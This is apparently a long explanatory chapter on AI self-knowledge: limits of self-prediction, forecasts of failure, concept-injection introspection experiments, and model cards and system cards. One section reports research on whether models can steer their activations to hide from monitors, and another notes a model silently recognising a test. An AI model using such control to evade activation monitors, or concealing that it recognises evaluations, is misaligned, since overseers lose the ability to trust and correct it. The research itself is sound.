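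Each *x* is an attribute, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each *p* is its weight. If quietness had a weight of 0.7, capacity 0.2 and all other attributes zero, a quiet, small machine (0.9 for quietness, 0.1 for capacity) would score 0.65. A noisy, large one (0.3 and 0.9) would score 0.39, so the model should choose the first. The training examples contain only the choices. After training, the researchers ask the model in a separate conversation to state the weights.

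In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated this experiment with 100 characters and open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes. They used each model's choices to infer the weights it actually used, then compared these with the weights it reported. A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose correctly long before it could report why. Early in training, its choices already matched the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

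Smaller models learned to choose almost as well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately. After training, the reports of those with 4 and 8 billion parameters even tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues improved the reports of a 14-billion-parameter model by training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that the learned preferences must be stored early enough in the network for later layers to put them into words. The models that reported accurately and those that did not both chose well, so a user could not have told them apart by their choices alone.

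Training a model directly on its own record has had narrower effects. Blandfort and Pawar found that it could improve a model's predictions of the behaviour in the record, but that it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviour, or from specific questions to general ones. The method in *Self-CTRL* instead makes a model's behaviour fit its explanations. With either method, designers have to measure the behaviour again after training, because training changes it.

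### The limits of self-prediction

Logic also sets a limit on self-knowledge. A program can be written to receive a prediction of its next answer, "yes" or "no", and always give the other one. No prediction shown to this program can be correct, however powerful the predictor. An outsider can still predict the answer perfectly by hiding the prediction from the program, but this is impossible for a self-model that the program reads before it answers. In 1936 Alan Turing used a similar construction to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running.

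The difficulty disappears if a system reacts to forecasts gradually. Suppose the bank's assistant works more carefully when it expects to fail, so that after a forecast *q* its real chance of success is 0.9 − 0.4*q*. A correct forecast must satisfy

q = 0.9 − 0.4q, so q = 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64

A forecast of 64% then leads to a success rate of 64%. At least one such matching forecast exists whenever the chance of success changes continuously with the forecast. The contrary program has no matching forecast because its answer jumps from one extreme to the other.

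A second limit concerns time. A system might try to predict itself by simulating its entire run, step by step. Let *T* be the duration of the run, including the simulation, and *r* the time needed for everything else. On the same hardware, the simulation takes at least as long as the run it reproduces, so

T ≥ T + r

which is impossible if *r* is greater than zero. The simulation would have to contain a simulation of itself, and so on without end. The system can avoid this by simulating only the task and leaving out the act of prediction. But an exact simulation of the task takes as long as the task, so the system might as well do the work.

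These arguments rule out a self-model that is complete and guaranteed to be right in every case, but not one that is approximate or usually right. Bongard's robot simulated its body but not the program that controlled it, and it could try out thousands of movements in simulation for each one it made. A forecast of success likewise takes little compute because it leaves out nearly all the steps of the work. The arguments also don't account for the error of a model that forecasts a 73% success rate but solves only 35% of its tasks. Designers can reduce that error by comparing past forecasts with results.

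### Warnings and declined tasks

A system that forecasts its own failures can decline the tasks it would probably fail. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering a model nine programming contracts in sequence. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts and could accept or decline each new one. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. It could solve about half of the contracts, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

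By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more reluctant to accept contracts, but no better at recognising which ones it could fulfil. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

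A missed warning and a false alarm have different consequences for users, so an average error rate isn't enough. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, across all models and ways of asking, agents gave 62% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of successful attempts a chance below 30%. Telling agents to look for bugs reduced the share of failures that got a high forecast from 72% to 45%, but about doubled the cost per task.

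A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Khaitan and colleagues' results show the opposite problem. If ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had attempted only the conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, it would have skipped 65 of its 78 failures, but also 5 of its 9 successes. A mathematician with little computing time might accept that, but one who wanted as many proofs as possible would not.

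Warnings about rare errors are mostly false alarms, even when the self-model is fairly good. Suppose the bank's assistant misreads 30 of 1,000 applications, and it flags half of these along with a tenth of the applications it read correctly. The clerk then receives 112 warnings, of which 15 are justified. Checking 112 applications at random would find only three or four errors. But the clerk will still find nothing wrong with about seven in eight of the flagged applications and may stop checking them. The other 15 misread applications will arrive without a warning.

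## Whether a model's reports draw on its internal states

If a clerk asks the bank's assistant what prompted a warning, it might reply that it hesitated between reading a digit as a 1 and as a 7. The clerk can check the form to see whether the digit is ambiguous, but cannot see whether the assistant hesitated.

A language model can describe its internal states without consulting them. Its training text is full of people describing their doubts, hunches and changes of mind, which gives it "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents" (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). The human accounts are often wrong too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 finding by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

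Philosophers and psychologists still argue about introspection in humans. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some think it is closely related to consciousness and others consider it an elaborate illusion. The experiments on language models address the narrower question of whether a model's report depends on the state it describes, which researchers can investigate without deciding whether the model is conscious.

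### Three definitions of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the least demanding definition of introspection. It requires only that an internal state help cause an accurate report of that state. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence and could then correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. A high temperature makes the sentence wilder, and the wild sentence leads the model to report a high temperature, so the setting causes the report.

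Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that an outsider could also infer a model's temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well. Song's team therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the model must report its state more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less.

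The blogger Grace Kind points out another weakness of the temperature example. When the temperature is set high, a user can still write the model's sentence for it, such as a plain statement about elephants. A model that judges its temperature by that text will get it wrong.

Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A model uses its activations for everything it does. For example, it draws on an internal representation of sentiment to judge whether a review is positive, but this is not usually called introspection. They therefore also require a second-order representation, which is a representation of another internal state. They compare this to programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, but a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

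The difference matters when a model predicts its own answer to a question. It could silently work out the answer and read off the result. An outsider cannot see that work, so the model has privileged access, but it needs only a representation of the answer and none of its own thinking. The three definitions therefore give different verdicts:

| Basis of the report | Causal link | Privileged access | Second-order representation |
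|---|---|---|---|
| A fact learned in training, such as "I am a language model" | No | No | No |
| Temperature, inferred from the model's own text | Yes | No | No |
| The model's likely answer, found by silently working it out | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| An internal record that a particular thought is present | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a model has privileged access to its own states also depends on what an outsider can do. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with invented characters, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned random preferences. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the preferences that drove their choices. An outsider who saw only one conversation could not have worked out those preferences. But Singh and colleagues note that someone who can collect many of the model's choices can estimate the preferences from them, as the researchers did. A bank that can run its assistant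 on thousands of test applications is in that position, so such a report might save it work, but the bank could learn the same things without it.

### How concept injection works

Researchers can check a report about an internal state only if they know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, arranged this by putting a known concept into the model's activations, a form of steering. The experiment works as follows:

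1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations just before it replies.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept.
3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model answers, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at one layer.
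5. Another language model judges the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the word.
6. The researcher repeats the question without an injection to count false alarms.

In symbols, with *a* for the recorded activations, *h* for the activations during the test and *s* for the strength of the injection:

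v(bread) = a(bread) − average a(other words)

h′ = h + s × v(bread)

The order of detection and naming matters because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write about bread. If it wrote a sentence about bread first, it could notice the oddity by reading its own text. For a similar reason, Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought, not what it is thinking about. A model steered towards "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce the most likely next word, which would be "love". To answer "yes" to a question it would otherwise answer with "no", it must somehow detect that something is different.

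### Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the layer and injection strength that gave the best results. That layer was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 performed similarly, and most older Claude models did worse. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

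In one successful trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Very strong injections made it lose track of the question. When the concept was "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

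Even in successful trials, the experiment can verify only that Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept. The model often added other details, for example that the thought felt overly intense, and Lindsey warns that it may have made these up.

Lindsey also changed the test to rule out simpler explanations:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inject concepts during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | Injection makes the model say "yes" to anything | No increase in "yes" |
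| Invite the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | It says "yes" to get a chance to mention the word | Still detected 18% of injections |
| Inject random vectors | Any disturbance has the same effect | Detected 9 of 100, and only at a much greater strength |
| Ask only whether it is experiencing anything unusual | It needs to be told about injections | "Yes" rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the concept |

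These controls rule out a general bias towards "yes" in Opus 4.1. They also show that its success depended heavily on the prompt that explained the experiment. Training also mattered, because models trained only to predict text detected injected thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms, and some variants trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

In another of Lindsey's tests, the prompt did not mention injection. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, for example "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes said it had meant to say it.

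Injecting a vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" only after the reply. Opus 4.1 therefore seems to check its earlier activations when deciding whether a word was its own, rather than only rereading the conversation. When it said the word was its own, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A single answer can therefore combine a report that depends on an internal state with an invented explanation. The injection worked best at a different layer from the one in the main experiment, which suggests that models have several narrow introspective mechanisms rather than one general one.

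### Follow-ups on open-weight models

Outside researchers cannot inject anything into Claude, because Anthropic does not release its weights. They have repeated the experiment on open-weight models, with conflicting results.

Some models carry a signal that their answers do not show. In *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters whether anything had been injected into its activations. With a plain question, it reported only 0.3% of injections, although an injection slightly raised the probability it gave to "yes". When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier activations, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the explanation had merely made the model more likely to say "yes", false alarms should have risen much more.

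The researchers could also recover up to 1.66 bits of information from the model's output about which of nine concepts they had injected. That is slightly more than the roughly 1.58 bits needed to narrow nine candidates to three. Identifying the concept with certainty would take log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

The habit of denying may come from training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads a model to refuse requests, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even for concepts not used to train the vector. Macar and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompts bring out only part of the ability.

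Singh and colleagues object that extra training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing one. They cite a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms after other researchers trained it for the task. The objection is important to anyone studying whether models introspect, but less so to an engineer who only wants a working detector.

Other attempts failed. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no success on a far larger model, even after trying many injection strengths and several layers. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept, the model's text was nonsense. *Introspection or entropy?* tests whether injection also makes open-weight models more likely to say "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that these models do not meet its conditions for introspection. A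 general bias toward "yes" cannot explain all the positive results, because Lindsey did not find one in Opus 4.1, and in the Qwen model injection shifted answers to unrelated questions less than answers to the question about injection.

### Detecting an anomaly without knowing its content

A model may detect that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open-weight models. These models detected injections, but when they guessed the concept wrong, their guesses were unrelated to it. The most common wrong guess was "apple". One of Lindsey's Claude variants also tended to say "apple" without an injection, so the word seems to be a default answer.

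Lederman and Mahowald attribute the correct guesses to steering. Injecting "bread" into a model makes it more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has identified the concept. Lindsey's rule that detection must come before naming shows that the model did not detect the injection by reading its own text, but the name that follows may still result from steering. The evidence is therefore stronger for detection than for identification.

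*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and describes a similar split, which it calls partial introspection. A self-report of this kind would give an engineer a reason to inspect the model, but the model's account of the fault would be little better than a guess.

### Self-reports that the input can explain

Another kind of experiment leaves the activations unchanged and tests whether the model can learn sentence labels based on them. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a measurement of the model's activations. They gave the model labeled examples and then had it label new sentences. It had some success, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

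Singh and colleagues tested whether the models could have reported the measurement accurately from the sentences alone. A measurement that separates right from wrong will mostly follow the meaning of the text, and a sentence such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes a wrong. When they shuffled the moral labels before creating the measurement, it still captured something about the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

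For other labels, which came from the main directions of variation in the activations, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. These classifiers had no access to the model's later activations, but they predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They obtained a similar result for an experiment on conflicting beliefs, such as when a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt provides evidence that it is Rome. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the model's activations represented each answer, and asked the model to predict whether that strength was low, middle or high. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about the learned answer and 42% about the answer in the prompt, while classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right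 57% and 50% of the time. For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers did about as well as the model or slightly better. The classifiers may succeed simply because well-known names go with stronger beliefs.

These controls remove the evidence for privileged access in both experiments, because an outsider could have done equally well from the text. They do not show that the models lack such access. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the same experiment might still show that the models have it.

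### Misleading prompts that models take for injections

A classifier that sees only the text cannot detect concept injection, because the text is the same with and without it. Singh and colleagues accept that the method tests privileged access. They object that Lindsey's trials were all either normal or injected, so a model that could only tell that something was unusual would score the same as one that recognised interference with its activations.

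Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. The researchers then added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Both models also reported injected thoughts when they had only read this misleading prompt.

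The models could choose only "injection" or "no injection", so they had no good way to describe a manipulative prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "manipulated prompt" as a third option. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

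The models may still have used their activations to detect the injections, since nothing in the text could have revealed them. But they reported more than they had detected. The bank would need different remedies for a manipulative instruction hidden in an applicant's letter and for a fault in the model, and an engineer could not learn from these models' reports which had occurred.

Singh and colleagues could not run their control on the Claude models Lindsey used, so Claude might pass it. They add that passing would not establish a second-order representation, because a model could learn to recognise the typical signs of an injection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain activations were unusually large. Stronger evidence would be an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing but not to large activations alone, and that the model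 also uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers.

### Whether models can control their activations

A model that could control its activations might be able to hide what it was doing from monitors that read them. Lindsey told models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations represented the word more strongly than when the models were told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, this representation faded by the last layer and so had practically no effect on the text.

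But the prompt named the word, so the model only had to process what it had read. Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test, modelled on experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, it received a score from 0 to 100 from a probe on its activations, and it had to raise the score without knowing what the probe measured. For half of the comparison, the researchers reversed the score, so that raising it meant moving the activations in the opposite direction.

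Aoki and colleagues tried 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, and found a statistically significant effect in the right direction in 45. The effects were small and inconsistent. Qwen3 8B accounted for 19 of the 45, while the larger Qwen3 32B accounted for only 6. In the sentiment tests, the model repeated a neutral sentence while a probe measured how positive the model's activations were. At the middle layer, the measured positivity rose over time even when the score rewarded lower positivity or was random.

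The result is mildly reassuring for monitoring, but only for the four open-weight models tested. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing the test does not prove that a model lacks control, and that more capable or differently trained models might do better.

### Looking for a shared cause

If a model's report and its behaviour have a common cause, researchers may be able to find it inside the network. Atkinson and colleagues looked for one in the models they had trained on the preferences of invented characters. They built 32 pairs in which both models made good choices but only one described its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns.

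On a scale where 1 means identical, the patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task. Recovering the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate models. Both findings suggest that these models used some of the same stored preferences to choose and to report.

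The test does not require anyone to understand the report, so in principle it could work on reports that people cannot check. However, the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score for one model is not yet strong evidence that its reports are inaccurate. The preferences were also much simpler than the considerations behind most real decisions.

Reports may cover only a small part of what a model does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that models have a limited set of internal representations available for reporting and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If an applicant's postcode affects an assistant's decision through automatic processing, the assistant may be unable to report this, even if it describes everything it can. A model may also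 leave out what it could report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude's activations that it had recognised a test, although it did not say so.

### What a self-report is worth as evidence

The broadest review so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published in December. Shiller reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models, examined how the models' answers related to a tendency to deny having mental states, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it, though a definitive answer isn't yet possible.

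The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test directly. Shiller argues that researchers with special access must now show that their models are different, since simpler explanations account for similar results in open-weight models. This demand is fair because some open-weight models matched Claude's pattern in the original test and then failed the stricter one. Anthropic could help settle the matter by running the misleading-prompt control on its own models.

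The value of a report to designers depends on how they ask for it. In Lindsey's main experiment, Opus 4.1 correctly reported about 20% of injections and raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. When asked only whether anything was unusual, the model said "yes" in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, so a "yes" was only about twice as likely when there was an injection. Engineers would more often have to ask this general question, because they wouldn't know in advance what kind of fault to describe in the prompt.

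Designers may be able to train models to report more accurately. When Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on examples of accurate reports, the correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75 for characters not included in the training. Reports about preferences the models already had also improved. The researchers could measure these gains only because they could calculate the true preferences from the models' choices. When designers can't check reports this way, they should treat a report as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input.

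Users usually see only the model's words and cannot run control experiments. A confidence figure can still help them if someone has checked such figures against results on hundreds of forms, whether or not the figure comes from introspection. A sentence about hesitating has not been checked this way. A clerk who reads that the assistant hesitated over a digit would learn more by asking which digit it means and then looking at the form.

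## How to document a system's limitations

If a bank's engineers have tested an AI assistant on handwritten forms, they know roughly how often it misreads digits. The clerk who uses it should not have to discover this from the assistant's own remarks. Developers pass on such findings in several standard kinds of document, which differ mainly in whether they describe the data, the model or the whole service.

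### Datasheets for datasets

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for machine learning datasets, because a model is unlikely to work well if its training data don't match the conditions it is used in. The paper cites a study of three commercial programs that classified people's gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women reached 33%.

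A datasheet contains the creators' answers to seven groups of questions: why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One question is whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, how the creators checked that the sample is representative. The bank's engineers would have to answer that their records contain hardly anyone who earns a year's income in one harvest. They could find this out before training the loan model, since Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data.

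Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. They also reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. A datasheet is only the creators' account of their data, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend it as proof of what a dataset contains.

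### Model cards

A datasheet can show that seasonal workers are missing from the data, but not how badly the model performs on them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed reporting performance in a one- to two-page document that accompanies each trained model. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers should break the results down by group and condition and give confidence intervals where possible.

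Documentation should also report results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, which separate figures for sex and race would not have shown.

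One of the paper's sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men overall than among women. The card warns that the test did not cover race or skin type, because the photographs had no such labels. This warning follows from the template, in which developers list the factors that could affect performance, list the ones they tested, and explain any difference, so that readers can see what was not checked.

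In the intended-use section of a model card, developers also state which uses to avoid, for example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and that standardisation is unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon, so they also recommend outside audits.

### FactSheets and system cards

Most customers buy a service, which may combine several models. A speech translator, for example, needs one model to recognise speech, another to translate it and a third to speak the result. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) argues that suppliers should test and document the service as a whole, because safe components can make an unsafe system and unsafe components can sometimes make a safe one. The proposal, developed at IBM, is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity,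 in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, usually after doing its own tests.

A FactSheet includes the intended use of the output, the test data and results, the expected performance on unfamiliar data, and the date of the last update. Arnold and colleagues do not want suppliers to choose their own metrics and test conditions, because suppliers could choose flattering ones. What belongs in the document also depends on who will read it. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that consults both the people who supply the facts and those who will use them. IBM has applied the method to nearly two dozen models.

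Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which cover safeguards as well as the model and devote much of their space to dangerous abilities. These cards are far longer than the original model cards, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

A system can have limitations that its underlying model does not. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If Fable's safeguards block a biologist's harmless question, that is a limitation of the system rather than the model.

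### Intended and observed behaviour

Some developers also publish documents that describe how they want a model to behave. One example is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training. Under the constitution, Claude should generally give priority to safety when its aims conflict, and safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Only tests can show how often Claude meets this standard, and Anthropic reports its tests in system cards.

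Users need a statement of intended behaviour to tell whether a refusal is a fault or a design decision. They also need test results, or they may mistake what the developer hopes the system will do for what it does. Suppose the bank instructs its assistant to flag every unclear digit, but the assistant flags only half of them in tests. A clerk who has read only the instructions will think an unflagged digit is safe.

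### What a useful entry contains

Developers often describe limitations too vaguely for anyone to act on, as in "may produce inaccurate output". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises similar disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", which omit the test used, the failures observed and the conditions that make those failures worse.

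Suppose the bank's engineers test the assistant on 400 handwritten and 400 typed income documents, picked at random from last year's applications. They could replace that sentence with this entry, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The applicant's income document is handwritten. |
| Failure | The assistant reports a yearly income more than 5% away from the true figure and gives no warning. |
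| Measured rate | Handwritten: 36 of 400, or 9% (95% interval 6.6% to 12.2%). Typed: 4 of 400, or 1% (0.4% to 2.5%). |
| Version tested | Assistant 2.3, with the model snapshot of 6 August 2026 and the system prompt of 14 October 2026. Tested in November 2026. |
| Who is affected | Mostly seasonal and self-employed applicants. The figure was too low in 27 of the 36 errors, which could lead to a wrongful refusal. |
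| What to do instead | Read the income from the document and type it in before looking at the assistant's figure. |
| Not tested | Photographs taken by phone, documents with crossings-out, and languages other than German. |

The failure needs an exact definition because two testers would otherwise count differently. One might include a figure that is off by €10, while another might count only errors that change the decision. With the 5% threshold, an outsider can repeat the test and check the entry.

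The separate rates for handwritten and typed documents are more useful than an average. If 5% of the bank's income documents are handwritten, the overall error rate is

0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.4%

A clerk who knew only this figure might reasonably stop checking, even though the assistant misreads one handwritten document in eleven. The two intervals are far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

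Engineers can easily leave out the last row because they have no results to put in it. But a clerk who finds no warning about phone photographs may assume that the assistant reads them well, when nobody has tested this.

The full entry suits an auditor or an engineer. For a clerk at the counter, a short message is enough if it appears when they open a handwritten document: "Enter the income yourself. The assistant misreads about 1 in 11 of these."

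### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows how a leading developer reports limitations. Its executive summary includes several results that are worse than those of Claude Opus 5, the previous version, or of other models:

| Reported limitation | How Anthropic found it | What the summary leaves vague |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances | Tests with a single request | The size of the drop |
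| Worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance, and on influence operations | Tests with conversations of several turns | How often it gave harmful help, and how serious that help was |
| Refused malicious requests least often of the models tested | Tests as an agent in coding and computer use, without the extra safeguards of the released product | How often the released product would comply |
| Filters against cyber misuse that also block legitimate requests | No method given | How often this happens, and when it will improve |

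The summary names specific topics and compares the new model with the old one, but it gives the results in words rather than numbers. "Slightly lower" could mean a fall from 99.5% to 99% or from 96% to 93%, and a pharmacy planning to use the model would want to know which. Anthropic is more helpful on election integrity, where it describes the results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error, so readers know the difference may be due to chance.

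The result on malicious requests is the easiest to misread, because Anthropic switched off the product's additional safeguards for these tests. The result applies to the model without them, not to what a customer would normally use. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. Both results could come from a general tendency to refuse less, which a security company might welcome.

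Some of the limitations in the card are reassuring to anyone worried about weapons, though they are drawbacks for a legitimate laboratory. Anthropic had previously identified weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1 that it considered serious enough to rule out a higher rating for biological and chemical risk. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them, and these limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

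No general system card can cover how well the model reads the bank's forms, so the bank has to test that itself and write its own entries.

Readers also need to know who ran a test and with what access. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by the outside evaluator METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR discloses that it relied on API access and information from Anthropic, that the agreement was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Readers could not take these conditions into account if the card had mentioned only "external testing".

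### Cards that document the evaluation

Even a precise rate can mislead if it depends on how the testers phrased their prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth demonstrate this in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted how often the text contained stereotyped keywords. They used four types of prompt and varied the wording, sampling settings and random seed.

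The study took 5% as the rate that a typical audit would flag. The rate exceeded 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one of these prompt types could therefore have accurately reported a problem for every group or for none.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" that documents the evaluation itself. Testers record the prompts and their variants, the sampling settings, the number of outputs per prompt, the uncertainty, the scoring method, and the version of the system they used, including its safeguards. They also report how often the model refused to answer for each group. Refusing one group more often than another is unequal treatment, but many audits discard refusals as missing data.

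The demonstration covers one small model, so it does not show how often such reversals occur. Vladimirova and colleagues say the card would be less urgent if large studies found that conclusions stayed the same across prompts, scoring methods and refusal policies. The same information would still be useful for other kinds of test. In a card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI shows results as a curve over levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, so a customer who pays for little reasoning can look up how the model performs at that level.

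### Machine-readable and interactive cards

A bank comparing 50 models cannot closely read 50 long model cards, but software can search and compare the cards if they have fixed fields. Chae and colleagues write that a card on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, is a text file with a header of structured data. They propose adding fields for the other models that influenced a model, for example by generating its training data. Without these fields, a business that adapts an open-weight model cannot tell whether the model inherited a behavior or a fault from another model.

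Structured fields can also require evidence. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) contains a form for describing datasets in which each "yes" needs a reason and a reference to a supporting passage. A program can check that both are there, but someone still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the answer.

Interactive cards let readers explore results that a printed table would fix. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a slider for the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. The bank's managers could move it and see unpaid loans rise as wrongful refusals fall. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better.

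### Cards that language models write

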